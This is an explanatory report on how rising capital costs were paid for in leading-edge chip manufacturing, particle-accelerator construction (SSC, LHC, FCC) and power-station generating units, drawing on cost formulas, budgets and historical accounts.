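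Chip makers keep their costs per wafer secret, so outsiders can't settle the matter, and the prices customers pay are an unreliable guide to those costs. TSMC's gross margin, the share of its revenue left after manufacturing costs, was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so customers paid about three times what production cost. A rise in that margin could make transistors more expensive for customers even while TSMC's costs fell.

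AI buyers can still get more computing per dollar if transistors stop getting cheaper, because designers can use the same transistors better. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how AI chips do this by running many calculations at once, using shorter, less precise numbers, and spending less time fetching data from memory. These methods help explain how the performance per dollar of Nvidia's AI chips rose about 37-fold in under a decade while gains from smaller transistors were shrinking. Some of these gains can't go on for long, since calculations fail when numbers have too few digits.

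### How customers paid for it

CSET also wrote that the chip industry's capital and talent costs were growing at an "unsustainable rate". Whether the growth is sustainable depends on revenue. ICLE reports that US chip firms' combined spending on capital and research rose 6.4% a year, from about $28 billion in 2001 to $119.5 billion in 2024. Yet this spending stayed at around 30% of sales throughout.

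But the price of a leading-edge fab rose by 13.7% a year between 1998 and 2018, far faster than the 6.4% annual growth in spending. If both rates persist, the number of new fabs that a fixed share of spending can buy will fall by 6% a year, halving roughly every ten years. The comparison is loose because the periods differ and the spending figure includes research and companies without fabs. Still, it shows how the cost of a plant could rise for decades while spending stayed a steady share of sales. The industry built fewer of the most expensive plants and shared them among more customers.

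TSMC invests a larger share of its revenue than the industry as a whole does. Its capital expenditure has mostly been between 30% and 50% of revenue since 2009, with a peak of 52.5% in 2021. Spending fell from about $36 billion in 2022 to $29 billion in 2024, then rose steeply again as demand for AI chips grew. In July 2026 the company raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion. In October it raised its sales growth forecast to 44% but left the budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports.

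TSMC's quarterly results and its forecast for the fourth quarter imply revenue of about $176 billion for 2026. Capital expenditure will therefore take about 35% of revenue, near the low end of the company's usual range, even though the budget is more than double the 2024 figure. TSMC can pay for this out of current income, since its operations brought in roughly $53 billion in cash in the second and third quarters and it spent $29.5 billion on capital. Analysts' forecasts of its 2027 capital expenditure average $75 billion, Zhang reports, and UBS expects $90 billion. Even $90 billion would be 51% of 2026 revenue, slightly less than the share TSMC spent in 2021.

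Revenue arrives in time because profits from the two previous nodes pay for the next fab, EmbeddedRelated explains. Chipmakers spread the cost of a fab's equipment over four or five years in their accounts, and after that the fab can keep selling chips with little depreciation to cover. ICLE cites independent estimates that TSMC's most profitable node in 2024 was its 7-nanometre process, which had been in production since 2018.

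TSMC still has to commit the money long before it knows the demand. It says that developing a node like A14, building the capacity and reaching volume production takes five to seven years. To reduce the risk, it studies the plans of its customers and of their customers, and has sent teams to check on construction and power supply at American data centres.

### One plant for many customers

Until the 1980s, a company with a new chip design generally needed its own fab or space in a competitor's. TSMC, founded in 1987, introduced the pure-play foundry, a factory that makes only other companies' chips. Customers such as Nvidia, which own no fabs, are called fabless. Standard design software and kits describing what a foundry's process can manufacture made it practical to separate design from manufacturing, because designers could prepare a chip without learning all the factory's secrets.

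Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and five designers each need a fifth of its output. Building one each would cost them $100 billion in total and leave 80% of the capacity idle, while sharing one would cost each designer $4 billion. Sharing therefore offsets a fivefold rise in the cost of a fab, which would take about twelve years if the cost doubles every 5.4 years. Once the fab is full, sharing can't offset further increases, which have to be covered by higher prices, more sales or lower profits.

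Large customers also made the foundry's investments less speculative. In 2010 Apple approached TSMC about making the processors for its phones, and TSMC agreed to take half of the order. According to an account that ICLE quotes, that half required TSMC to borrow $7 billion, invest $9 billion and put 6,000 employees to work on a new fab, which they brought into operation in eleven months. Neither company had another partner that could supply or buy chips at that volume, so both had a strong reason to keep the agreement.

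### From more than twenty manufacturers to three

The revenue needed to stay at the leading edge rose with the price of the plants. Press reports in 2003 said a company needed $7 billion in revenue to support a single new fab. Fifteen years later Paolo Gargini, who headed the industry's technology roadmap, thought a company probably needed $30 billion a year to supply a growing market and keep up its research.

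More than twenty firms made logic chips, the kind that process data, at the leading 130-nanometre node of the early 2000s. In early 2018, four were developing 7-nanometre chips or their equivalent: TSMC, Samsung, Intel and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries dropped out later that year, and the other three are still competing at the 2-nanometre generation. These counts depend on which nodes are treated as equivalent. Intel's 10-nanometre process, for example, roughly matches TSMC's 7-nanometre process, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle*.

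AMD and IBM stopped making their own chips by handing their factories to GlobalFoundries, which began in 2009 with AMD's manufacturing operations and took over IBM's in 2015. GlobalFoundries had planned to begin early production of 7-nanometre chips in spring 2018, but it stopped development that August because it thought the likely returns were too low for the risk. It continued to make chips on older nodes. TSMC was already making many of AMD's best processors by then, so AMD could continue to design leading-edge chips without manufacturing them.

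Intel ran into trouble because it tried to avoid EUV in its 10-nanometre process by exposing layers repeatedly with older machines, and the process ran years late. TSMC and Samsung adopted EUV, and by 2020 Intel had lost a lead it had held for decades. ICLE considers Intel's choice reasonable given what it knew at the time, since EUV was unproven and required costly changes to the rest of the process. In 2025 Intel said it might cancel its future 14A process unless it found a major customer. Samsung was also about to delay its Texas plant for lack of customers when Tesla placed a large order.

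Production of AI chips is even more concentrated, with TSMC making nearly all leading-edge ones, Epoch AI reports. Elon Musk's Terafab project plans its own fab and could become a fourth builder. However, TSMC is discussing a partnership with Terafab, and Wei insists that TSMC would have to operate any plant they share. The economist John Sutton's theory of sunk costs predicts such concentration where rivals compete through ever larger fixed investments.

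### Sharing the cost of the machines

Consolidation doesn't cover every cost, because manufacturers also depend on suppliers that are too small to develop the next machines alone. In 2012 ASML asked its largest customers to share the cost of its research. Intel, Samsung and TSMC together bought 23% of its shares for about €3.9 billion and promised about €1.4 billion more for research over five years. The three were competitors, and any of them could buy the resulting machines, but they needed the machines more than they needed to keep them from one another.

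Part of that research money was for another project, the move from 300-millimetre to 450-millimetre wafers. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area, so each pass through a machine could yield more than twice as many chips. But suppliers would have had to redesign almost every tool in the fab, then sell fewer of them to a handful of customers. According to *Semiconductor Processing*, an online reference work, the industry's consortium cancelled the move in 2017 after its studies found no economic benefit. The industry has not moved to a larger wafer since. The same manufacturers kept paying for EUV, which could give them smaller transistors as well as lower costs.

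### Grants, tax credits and a stake in Intel

Governments had shared costs before. In 1987, after Japanese companies had taken much of the memory chip market, 14 American manufacturers and the US government set up SEMATECH, a research consortium. The government matched the companies' contributions. By 1994 the American industry had recovered, and SEMATECH's board voted to stop taking federal money after 1996. The consortium also helped start the industry's technology roadmaps, which showed equipment makers what the fabs would need and when.

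The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was far larger and paid for factories as well as research. It provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and a 25% tax credit for investment in chip plants. A 2025 tax law raised the credit to 35% for plants whose construction starts by the end of 2026. States added their own incentives. New York offered the memory maker Micron $5.5 billion over the life of a project that could reach $100 billion, according to the trade publication AMTS.

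In August 2025 the US government went further and took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded the company but not yet paid. That sum is less than half the projected price of one of Intel's new Arizona fabs, and the stake does not bring Intel the customers it says it needs for 14A.

TSMC's planned American investment has grown much faster than its government grants. It originally planned to invest $65 billion in three Arizona fabs, and the government awarded it $6.6 billion in grants for them, about a tenth of the cost. Later commitments, including $100 billion added in July 2026, brought the total to $265 billion. Wei credited support from American customers and from federal, state and city governments, but said the schedule would depend on the market. By October, TSMC was also evaluating sites in Texas.

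### Did subsidy sustain the curve?

The case for subsidy is strongest in the early stages. Taiwan's government provided about half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, and American national laboratories did early work on EUV. Private investors might have funded both eventually, but nobody can say when. Public money may also preserve competition. Shih asked in 2018 whether the industry would push the frontier less with fewer rivals, and TSMC might feel less pressure to invest if Intel left. A 35% tax credit can also change a company's decision to build an individual American plant.

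The evidence suggests that customers, more than subsidies, have driven the growth in spending since then. The $39 billion in CHIPS Act incentives, spread over many companies and several years, is less than TSMC's capital budget for 2026 alone. The tax credit adds to that, but it applies only to plants in the United States, and TSMC is still building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, compared with five or six abroad. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to take three to four percentage points off its gross margin in the coming years, or $5 billion to $7 billion a year at 2026 revenue. A manufacturer that only wanted more capacity would avoid that cost, so subsidies and political pressure have probably affected where TSMC builds much more than how much it builds.

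Several chipmakers with generous public backing have failed to keep up. GlobalFoundries belonged to an Abu Dhabi government investment fund and still gave up on 7-nanometre chips. In China, around a dozen projects backed by provincial governments went bust after spending an estimated $50 billion to $100 billion without producing any revenue, according to ICLE. ICLE has a position to defend, since it opposes antitrust action that would treat the industry's profits as a sign of monopoly. But TSMC's accounts support its view that those profits pay for the next round of plants.

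AI customers now provide much of that income. High-performance computing, the category in which TSMC counts AI chips along with other processors, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If those sales halved and everything else stayed the same, annual revenue would fall to about $116 billion, and a capital budget of $62 billion would be 53% of it. TSMC spent nearly that share in 2021, when chips were scarce and it was expanding to meet demand. That share would be much harder to justify with sales falling and new fabs idle.

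## Particle accelerators, limited by a flat public budget

A chip maker can pay for a more expensive factory by selling chips, but accelerators built to study elementary particles earn no such income. Governments pay for them, and a successful machine does not enlarge the budget for the next one. Even so, for about sixty years governments funded machines whose energy and price rose rapidly. Since around 1990 the energy record has advanced much more slowly, although physicists know how to build more powerful machines than any they have built.

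### What more energy buys

An accelerator uses electric fields to push charged particles, such as protons or electrons, close to the speed of light. In circular machines, magnets bend the particles' path into a ring, so they pass through the same accelerating equipment many times. Physicists then collide the particles with a target or one another and study the debris. Because energy can turn into mass, a more energetic collision can create heavier particles.

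Physicists measure both energy and mass in electronvolts (eV), where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt. A GeV is a billion electronvolts and a TeV is a trillion. A proton has a mass of about 1 GeV, and the Z boson, which is related to the particle of light, has a mass of 91 GeV. Heavy particles like the Z decay almost at once, so physicists have to make them to study them.

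In *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale*, King argued that energy matters most in a collider by imagining that the physicists of 1950 had been given the two most energetic colliders of the 1990s. King concluded that they would quickly have worked out almost all of the Standard Model, today's theory of elementary particles, without the many smaller machines built in between. A high-energy machine can study light particles as well as the heavy ones that a low-energy machine cannot produce. King was advocating new colliders, but most of the field agreed that energy mattered most.

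Higher-energy machines also need higher collision rates, because the reactions of most interest become rarer roughly in proportion to the square of the energy. A machine with twice the energy needs about four times the collision rate to record as many of them. Builders therefore had to make beams more intense and focus them more tightly with each increase in energy, which added to the cost.

### The Livingston plot

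Accelerator builders track their progress on the Livingston plot, named after Stanley Livingston, who built the first circular accelerator with Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley in 1930. It shows the energy of each leading machine against its year of completion, on a logarithmic scale where exponential growth is a straight line. Energy rose by almost a factor of 100 every 25 years until about 1990, according to Tigner (2001), in *Does Accelerator-Based Particle Physics Have a Future?* This is 20% a year, or a doubling time of just under four years. For colliders alone, in which two beams meet head-on, Shiltsev (2014), in *High-Energy Particle Colliders*, gives a tenfold increase every decade until the early 1990s, or 26% a year.

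The slowdown is easy to see in the record-holding proton colliders. Their energies, listed in Shiltsev (2023), *Ultimate Colliders*, are the highest each machine reached, in some cases years after it opened.

| Collider | Opened | Collision energy | Ring | Growth per year since the previous machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR, CERN | 1971 | 0.063 TeV | 0.9 km | – |
| SppS, CERN | 1981 | 0.91 TeV | 6.9 km | 31% |
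| Tevatron, Fermilab | 1987 | 1.96 TeV | 6.3 km | 14% |
| Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN | 2009 | 13.6 TeV | 26.7 km | 9% |

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and Fermilab is its American counterpart near Chicago. No other machine has passed the LHC.

New accelerators became more expensive even though the cost per GeV fell, because physicists wanted much more energy. According to Tigner, the record energy of proton accelerators rose almost 2,000-fold over the forty years to 2001, while the cost per GeV fell by a factor of about ten. The price of a new machine therefore rose about 200-fold, or 14% a year. Tigner roughly estimated that inflation accounted for a factor of ten, which leaves a real increase of about twentyfold, or 8% a year.

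Tigner saw no near technical limit, since power consumption would not stop proton machines below hundreds of TeV, but their price had made them politically visible. An American advisory panel warned in 1980 that the field needed much cheaper designs, but the research that could have made future machines cheaper competed with the machines for the same budget. Long-range accelerator research received only about 1% of US spending on high-energy physics at the time, and just over 3% by 2001.

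### Fermi's $170 billion machine

In a 1954 talk to the American Physical Society, the physicist Enrico Fermi extended the curve by forty years. He imagined a proton accelerator with the radius of the Earth and magnets of 2 tesla (the unit of magnetic field strength), which would give each proton an energy of 5,000 TeV. As Battaglia (2007) recounts in *The International Linear Collider*, Fermi used Livingston's trends in energy and cost to predict that physicists could build it in 1994 for $170 billion.

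Nobody built anything of the kind, but 5,000 TeV overstates what the machine would have achieved. Fermi assumed that the beam would strike a stationary target, as beams did at the time. Most of the energy then goes into carrying the debris forward, and little is left for making new particles. When two equal beams collide head-on, nearly all of it is available:

stationary target: useful energy ≈ √(2 × beam energy × mass of the target particle)

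colliding beams: useful energy ≈ 2 × beam energy

With a beam of 5,000 TeV and a target proton of 0.001 TeV, the first formula gives about 3.2 TeV. Two colliding beams of 1.6 TeV each would give the same energy. The Norwegian engineer Rolf Wideröe applied for a patent on colliding beams in 1943, but the first colliders started up only in the early 1960s.

Superconducting magnets shrank the ring further. The beam energy that a ring can hold depends on its magnets and its size:

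beam energy in TeV ≈ 0.3 × magnetic field in tesla × bending radius in km

Iron magnets reach their limit at about 2 tesla. The LHC's magnets produce 8.3 tesla using coils of niobium-titanium wire, cooled with liquid helium until they lose their electrical resistance. At that field, a beam of 1.6 TeV needs a bending radius of just over 600 metres, about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's radius.

In 1994 the best machine was the Tevatron, which ran at 1.8 TeV, about 56% of the useful energy Fermi had projected. The LHC far exceeded that projected energy around 2010, at a total cost approaching $10 billion. Fermi's date was therefore about fifteen years too early, and his price was at least seventeen times too high. Extending the price trend of an existing design can be badly misleading, because engineers have a strong reason to abandon a design that is becoming unaffordable.

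### A formula for the price of a collider

Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, fitted a formula to the costs of 17 large machines, some of them built and others only designed:

cost = a × (L ÷ 10 km)^½ + b × (E ÷ 1 TeV)^½ + c × (P ÷ 100 MW)^½

The result is in billions of 2014 dollars. The term in L, the total length of tunnel, covers civil engineering. The term in E, the collision energy, covers the accelerating equipment and magnets. The term in P, the electrical power the site draws, covers the power supply, cooling and other infrastructure. Both a and c equal 2, while b depends on the technology that dominates the machine. It is 1 for ordinary magnets, 2 for superconducting ones, and 8 to 10 for machines that rely mainly on accelerating cavities, the metal chambers in which electric fields push the particles.

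The formula matches known costs to within about 30%. It assumes a new site and American accounting, which includes design work, overheads and a reserve for unexpected costs. European estimates leave out many of these, so the same project can look 2 to 2.5 times as expensive in American accounts. The formula leaves out the collision rate, although two machines of equal energy can differ tenfold in the amount of data they produce.

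For a proton collider of 100 TeV in a 100 km tunnel, drawing 400 MW, the calculation is:

2 × √10 + 2 × √100 + 2 × √4 = 6.3 + 20 + 4 = $30.3 billion

The table compares this with the LHC and with the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), which the United States began building in Texas but never finished. The last column gives the published costs as Shiltsev converted them to the same basis.

| | Tunnel | Energy | Power | Formula | From published costs |
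|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 27 km | 14 TeV | 40 MW | $12.0 billion | $7–11 billion |
| SSC | 87 km | 40 TeV | 100 MW | $20.5 billion | $19–25 billion |
| 100 TeV collider | 100 km | 100 TeV | 400 MW | $30.3 billion | – |

The formula overestimates the LHC's cost because CERN already had the tunnel and the smaller accelerators that feed the collider. Reusing existing machines could similarly cut the 100 TeV collider's cost by $6 billion to $10 billion. But an earlier version of the formula set b at 3 for superconducting magnets, which would raise the estimate to $40.3 billion.

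Because of the square roots, a machine four times as large in every respect costs only twice as much. By the formula, each TeV costs about $860 million at the LHC and $300 million at the 100 TeV collider, so bigger machines were still better value when governments stopped buying them.

### What the world could afford

Shiltsev estimated that the whole world spent about $3 billion a year on particle physics, and assumed that this would stay roughly constant. No more than a third of it could go to building one machine, because laboratories also had to run existing experiments and pay their staff. Construction would take about ten years. The limit follows:

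$3 billion a year × 1/3 × 10 years = $10 billion

All three factors are judgements. If builders took fifteen years, the limit would rise to $15 billion, still only half the price of the 100 TeV collider. To build that collider for $10 billion, engineers would have to fit it into 10 km of tunnel, run it on 100 MW and cut b to 0.6, less than a third of its value for today's superconducting magnets.

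By this measure, the SSC cost about twice what the world could afford, and the LHC cost roughly the limit. The match with the two projects' fates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shiltsev set the limit two decades after the SSC's cancellation and knew how both had turned out. But the method is simple and relies on who pays rather than the shape of the cost curve.

The field also concentrated its money on fewer machines. Shiltsev counts nine colliders running in the early 1990s and five in the early 2010s. If their total budget had stayed the same, each of the five could have cost 1.8 times as much as each of the nine, which is less than one doubling. Only the LHC is left at the highest energies, so closing rival machines can no longer free up money for a successor.

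### The Superconducting Super Collider

American physicists began designing the SSC in 1983, the year the government stopped work on a smaller collider, ISABELLE, at Brookhaven in New York. President Reagan's science adviser told the design committee to be "bold and greedy", according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013). Reagan approved the project in 1987. The ring was to be 87 km around and reach 40 TeV, more than 20 times the energy of the Tevatron.

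The first cost estimate for the Superconducting Super Collider was $4.4 billion. In 1989 a senior official at the Department of Energy said the department would build it for $5.9 billion or not at all, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993). The estimate reached $8.25 billion by the summer of 1992 and about $11 billion by the autumn of 1993. Some of the increase came from new calculations of how many particles the beam would lose, which forced a redesign of the roughly 10,000 magnets and added about $2 billion. A later department report found that the estimates had also omitted some costs from the start, including about $500 million for detectors, $400 million for running the laboratory before completion, and smaller sums for land and management.

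The collider's planners had counted on $2.6 billion from foreign governments and Texas. Texas promised $900 million and had paid $400 million by the end. The only pledge toward the other $1.7 billion was $50 million from India. Japan was the best hope, but its officials doubted that Washington was committed. In early 1993 the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, wanted President Clinton to write to the Japanese prime minister asking for $1 billion, but Clinton never sent the letter. The historian Michael Riordan (2016) found memos in which White House staff advised against the request, partly because it might suggest that the collider mattered more than Japanese aid to Russia.

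The project was also poorly managed. The Energy Department did not trust physicists to run one this large and brought in engineers from the defence industry, whose methods clashed with those of the physicists. For years the laboratory had no working system for tracking costs against the schedule. By the time managers installed one, in or after 1992, Congress already saw the project as out of control.

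In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to build the collider. In the summer of 1992 it voted to kill the project. The Senate rescued it but gave it $100 million less than requested, which delayed the work and raised its cost. That year's election brought in many new members who had promised to cut spending, and in the decisive House vote of October 1993, 81 of the 113 freshmen who voted opposed the collider. Congress cancelled it that month, after the builders had spent about $2 billion and dug roughly 24 km of tunnel.

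### Competing explanations

Few in Congress attacked the science. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the House opposition, called the project good science that was not affordable. Tigner also blamed the price and thought that an SSC costing around $1 billion might well have survived. But the same Congress kept paying for the space station, which cost far more and had many of the same problems. According to AIP, this was because the station supported more jobs, spread over more of the country. A spokesman for the collider similarly said that it was big enough to attract attention but too small for its jobs to protect it.

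Riordan considers the SSC too large for any single country. Reagan's officials had presented it as a way to regain American leadership, so other governments could join only as junior partners. That aim also kept the planned energy high, because a 20 TeV machine would have been too close to what CERN could build in a tunnel it was already digging. Members of Congress would have asked why the United States did not simply join CERN. Riordan thinks a 20 TeV collider, or an even smaller extension of Fermilab, would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson, the SSC's main target.

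The 20 TeV version is open to some doubt under Shiltsev's formula. Halving the SSC's length, energy and power together would have cut its cost by only 29%, to about $14.5 billion in 2014 dollars. Riordan and two co-authors estimate that building in Texas instead of beside Fermilab added about $2 billion, or some $3.3 billion in 2014 dollars. Subtracting that leaves about $11 billion, still slightly above Shiltsev's limit for the entire world. The smaller extension is more plausible, because Fermilab had proposed a collider of 4 to 5 TeV in 1983 and one version was projected to cost only about $600 million.

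Others blame a loss of nerve. Nicholas Samios, a former director of Brookhaven, called it "a lack of will", and Canelli (2026), in *Europe's Future Circular Collider could revolutionize particle physics*, attributes the different fates of the SSC and the LHC to the willingness to see the project through. CERN did make painful sacrifices to finish the LHC, but its budget and governing body made persistence much easier.

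Particle physics is also at a disadvantage in seeking money from any government because the work has no set end. The Manhattan Project and Apollo ended when they reached their goals, but each collider raises questions that require another collider to answer. Tigner observed that open-ended commitments are among the things that people who control public money like least.

### How CERN paid for the Large Hadron Collider

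CERN built the LHC in the tunnel of an earlier collider, LEP, and uses its older accelerators to supply the protons. Civil engineering for a machine of that length would cost $3.3 billion by Shiltsev's formula, so reuse may have saved much of that sum. CERN has built new machines on existing infrastructure for decades, so it also had an experienced team on site.

Under a treaty, CERN's member states pay fixed shares of its annual budget, which CERN puts at about 1.3 billion Swiss francs, and a Council of government delegates oversees it. CERN reports that Germany pays the most, 20.4% or 252 million francs in 2026, followed by France with 13.0%. The LHC never had to win a yearly vote in a parliament. When its managers revealed a large cost overrun in 2001, the Council dealt with it internally, and no legislature could summon CERN's director to explain it under oath, as Congress had done with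 the SSC's director.

The LHC's costs also rose, by some 54%, from an estimated 2.8 billion francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. These figures leave out staff and equipment that partner countries supplied, which is why the full cost was closer to $10 billion. The overrun was serious but smaller than the SSC's, whose estimate had multiplied by 2.5 before a fifth of the collider was complete.

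CERN paid for much of the LHC from its existing budget. It reduced its permanent staff by roughly 800 during construction, Canelli writes, and accepted a slow schedule. The Council approved the LHC 14 months after the SSC's cancellation, but gave final approval for the full 14 TeV design only in 1996, when Canada, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States had committed money or equipment. The United States eventually contributed about half a billion dollars, ten times the only foreign pledge to the SSC.

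A treaty budget protects a project from sudden cancellation but also limits its size. CERN's member states gave it a steady income, and CERN kept the LHC within that income by reusing existing facilities, cutting other costs and waiting.

### The Future Circular Collider and its Chinese rival

CERN's next proposal is too large for that approach alone. On 22 May 2026, its Council unanimously adopted a strategy that names the Future Circular Collider (FCC) as the preferred successor to the LHC. The decision does not approve construction. The Council asked management to work out a financially feasible funding plan so that the Council can decide by 2028 (CERN, 2026).

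The ring would be 91 km around. In its first phase it would collide electrons with positrons, their antiparticles, at up to 0.365 TeV, far below the LHC's energy. The ring has to be so large because electrons radiate energy when their path bends, and the loss rises with the fourth power of their energy. Physicists want to measure about three million Higgs bosons precisely, and electron collisions are cleaner than proton collisions because electrons are elementary. CERN would therefore be paying for precision first, though a proton collider of up to 100 TeV could follow in the same tunnel.

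The first phase would cost about €16 billion, or 15 billion Swiss francs, more than eleven times CERN's annual budget. That is also well above the $10.4 billion that Shiltsev's formula gave in 2014 for a similar machine with a slightly shorter tunnel, and inflation explains only part of the difference.

CERN expects to cover most of the cost from its regular budget, but Universe Magazine's *The world's largest new collider* puts CERN's share at only about half of the $19 billion total. The article reports hopes that the European Union will pay around 20%, private donors about $1 billion, and the United States $1 billion to $3 billion. Even if all of them paid, the project would be $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion short. Half the cost, spread over fifteen years, would take 38% of CERN's annual budget, slightly more than the third that Shiltsev thought a field could spare.

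Donors have been readier than governments to commit money. heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a group including the foundation of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the French internet billionaire Xavier Niel pledged €860 million. That is about 5% of the collider's price. In 2024 Germany's research ministry said it could not afford its expected share of €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation*. In October 2026 CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, was still trying to persuade European governments, whose budgets are strained by defence and ageing populations, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026). He pointed to industrial benefits such as better superconductors.

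China had planned a very similar but much cheaper machine, the Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC). Its designers estimated the cost at 36.4 billion yuan ($5.2 billion) and hoped to start building in 2027. But the Chinese Academy of Sciences left it out of the national plan for 2026 to 2030 and preferred a smaller, lower-energy collider, according to Fabiola Gianotti, then head of CERN (Taipei Times, 2025). The project's leader, Wang Yifang, told CERN Courier (2025) that the team would apply again in 2030 unless CERN's members had approved the FCC by then, in which case it would give up the CEPC and seek to join the FCC. In a slide presentation, Wang's colleague Lou (2026) calls the original goal of a working machine before 2040 "no longer achievable" and lists preparations for joining the FCC.

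China's withdrawal removes the argument that someone else will do the same physics more cheaply, and it may bring CERN another partner. It also removes competition that might have frightened European governments into paying.

If CERN's members approve the FCC in 2028, its first phase could start collecting data in the second half of the 2040s. The 100 TeV proton collider would not open until the 2070s. The record energy would then have grown by about 3% a year since the LHC opened, compared with 20% or more before 1990. In a paper for a 1999 workshop, King sketched how five more colliders could keep up the old pace and reach 1,000 TeV by the early 2040s. Governments have not agreed to build any of them.

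## Power stations, where larger units stopped being cheaper

Utilities sell the electricity they generate, so a bigger power station could pay for itself, unlike a bigger accelerator. For decades, larger stations made cheaper electricity, customers bought more of it, and the extra sales justified even larger stations. The real price of electricity in the United States fell by about 7% a year from 1899 to 1948, according to *Forward into the Past* (Gordon, 1992). It fell by only about 1% a year from 1948 to 1973, then rose over the next fifteen years. By the mid-1970s, manufacturers had stopped making generating units bigger.

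### A plateau that ended and one that lasted

A steam unit consists of a boiler, a steam turbine and a generator. Its capacity is its maximum output, in kilowatts (kW) or megawatts (MW, thousands of kilowatts). A 208 MW unit that started up in 1929 at State Line, on the Indiana-Illinois border, remained the largest in the world until 1954, according to ASME's *State Line Generating Unit 1*. Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, instead lists a 300 MW unit from 1930 as the largest, but also finds nothing larger until the mid-1950s.

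The largest coal-fired units in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, grew from 300 MW in 1955 to 1,300 MW in 1973. They grew 8.5% a year, doubling every eight and a half years. Much of the growth came early. *Design of 1000-MW Steam Turbine-Generator Unit for Ravenswood No 3* (Driscoll, Wilson and Rosenberg, 1964) already described a 1,000 MW unit for the New York utility Consolidated Edison. After 1973 the record stayed at about 1,300 MW for the rest of the century.

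After twenty years without a new size record, turbines began growing again in the years after 1950, partly because metallurgists had developed stronger alloys for wartime aircraft and artillery. A forecaster in 1950 could have mistaken that pause for a permanent limit. The second plateau looked much the same on a chart but lasted far longer.

### Why larger units were cheaper

Engineers estimated the cost of a larger unit with the six-tenths rule:

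cost of large unit ÷ cost of small unit ≈ (capacity of large unit ÷ capacity of small unit)^0.6

The rule works because a boiler's capacity depends roughly on its volume, while the metal it needs depends on its surface area, which grows more slowly. Doubling the capacity raises the cost by about 52%, so each kilowatt costs 24% less. A 1,300 MW unit should cost 44% less per kilowatt than a 300 MW unit.

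Larger units also made it affordable to use fuel more efficiently. Steam at a higher temperature and pressure gives up more of its energy to the turbine, but it needs expensive equipment, and a larger unit spreads that expense over more electricity. American power stations turned 3% of their fuel's energy into electricity in 1880, 22% in 1947 and about 33% by the late 1950s. The rise from 22% to 33% cut the fuel needed for each kilowatt-hour by about a third.

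### How the gains ran out

Efficiency then stopped improving. The theoretical limit for this kind of plant was about 48%, and a few of the best reached 40%, but higher efficiency required exotic steels that cost more than the fuel they saved. Steam in a typical unit of the 1960s was 100 degrees hotter than in the 1950s, which made corrosion fifty times as active. Units above 250 MW were also hardly more efficient than smaller ones.

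Manufacturers kept making generating units larger to save on construction costs, and the units became less reliable. In the largest turbines, a blade weighing 7 pounds could pull on its mounting with a force of 33 tons. Larger units were also more complex and took longer to cool down for repairs and heat up again. Between 1969 and 1980, 100 MW units were available 83% of the time, and 900 MW units only 63%.

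Under the six-tenths rule, a 900 MW unit should cost 58% less per kilowatt than a 100 MW unit. Allowing for the time each was out of service reduces the saving to 45%. But the final increases in size offered much smaller savings. Going from 600 MW to 900 MW should save 15% per kilowatt, and a drop in availability from 75% to 64% would cancel that saving even before any extra repair costs.

The historian Richard Hirsh calls the end of these improvements "technological stasis". In *Fifteen Years Later Whither Restructuring in the American Electric Utility System*, published in Technology's Stories, he traces it to both the hardware and the behaviour of executives and engineers. Before the Second World War, manufacturers had run each new type of unit and corrected its faults before designing the next. After the war, utilities struggled to keep up with demand they had encouraged through advertising,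 and pressed for larger units sooner. Manufacturers began to design each size before they had any experience of running the previous one. When problems appeared, most managers did not recognise how serious they were, or did not want to, according to the synopsis of Hirsh's 1989 book at the bookseller Blackwell's.

Some of the trouble therefore came from haste, not physical limits. The breakdown rate of Westinghouse equipment after its first year of service fell from 9% for units shipped in the late 1960s to 0.5% for those shipped in the early 1980s, but the size of the largest units did not start increasing again.

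### Technology or demand

Gordon argues that the technology faltered before the 1970s, when expensive fuel, inflation, environmental rules and slower growth in demand might each have stopped the growth in unit size. Efficiency levelled off in the late 1950s, and the units that broke down so often dated from the early 1960s. The main air-pollution law came in 1970 and the first oil shock in 1973.

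Demand may still explain why nobody tried again. American utilities' output grew about 6% a year from 1953 to 1973 but little more than 1% a year over the next decade. If demand had been the only obstacle, units should have started growing again after 1983, when electricity became cheaper and utility output grew 5% a year. They did not, though this is a weak test because utilities were opening very few plants by then. Most likely, technical problems eliminated most of the gain from larger units, and slow demand then removed the reason to solve those problems.

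### Nuclear reactors grew up faster

A nuclear power station also uses steam to drive a turbine, but a reactor supplies the heat. Wilson measured how long builders of several energy technologies took, and how many units they installed, before their largest units reached a tenth of the eventual maximum size. Builders of coal plants took about fifty years and installed more than 775 units, while nuclear builders took ten years and installed 25. Wilson thinks this rapid growth in size contributed to the complexity that later made reactors expensive.

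Danish manufacturers kept their wind turbines small for two decades, then increased the largest from 0.7 MW to 3 MW between 1997 and 2002. Early programmes in Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands started with large turbines and failed to establish a lasting industry.

*An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) cites real increases of 10% to 15% a year in the cost per kilowatt of American reactors from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, enough to double the cost every five to seven years. The main American dataset comes from *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007), which calculates the cost of electricity as it left each of 99 plants, including building, financing, fuel and operation.

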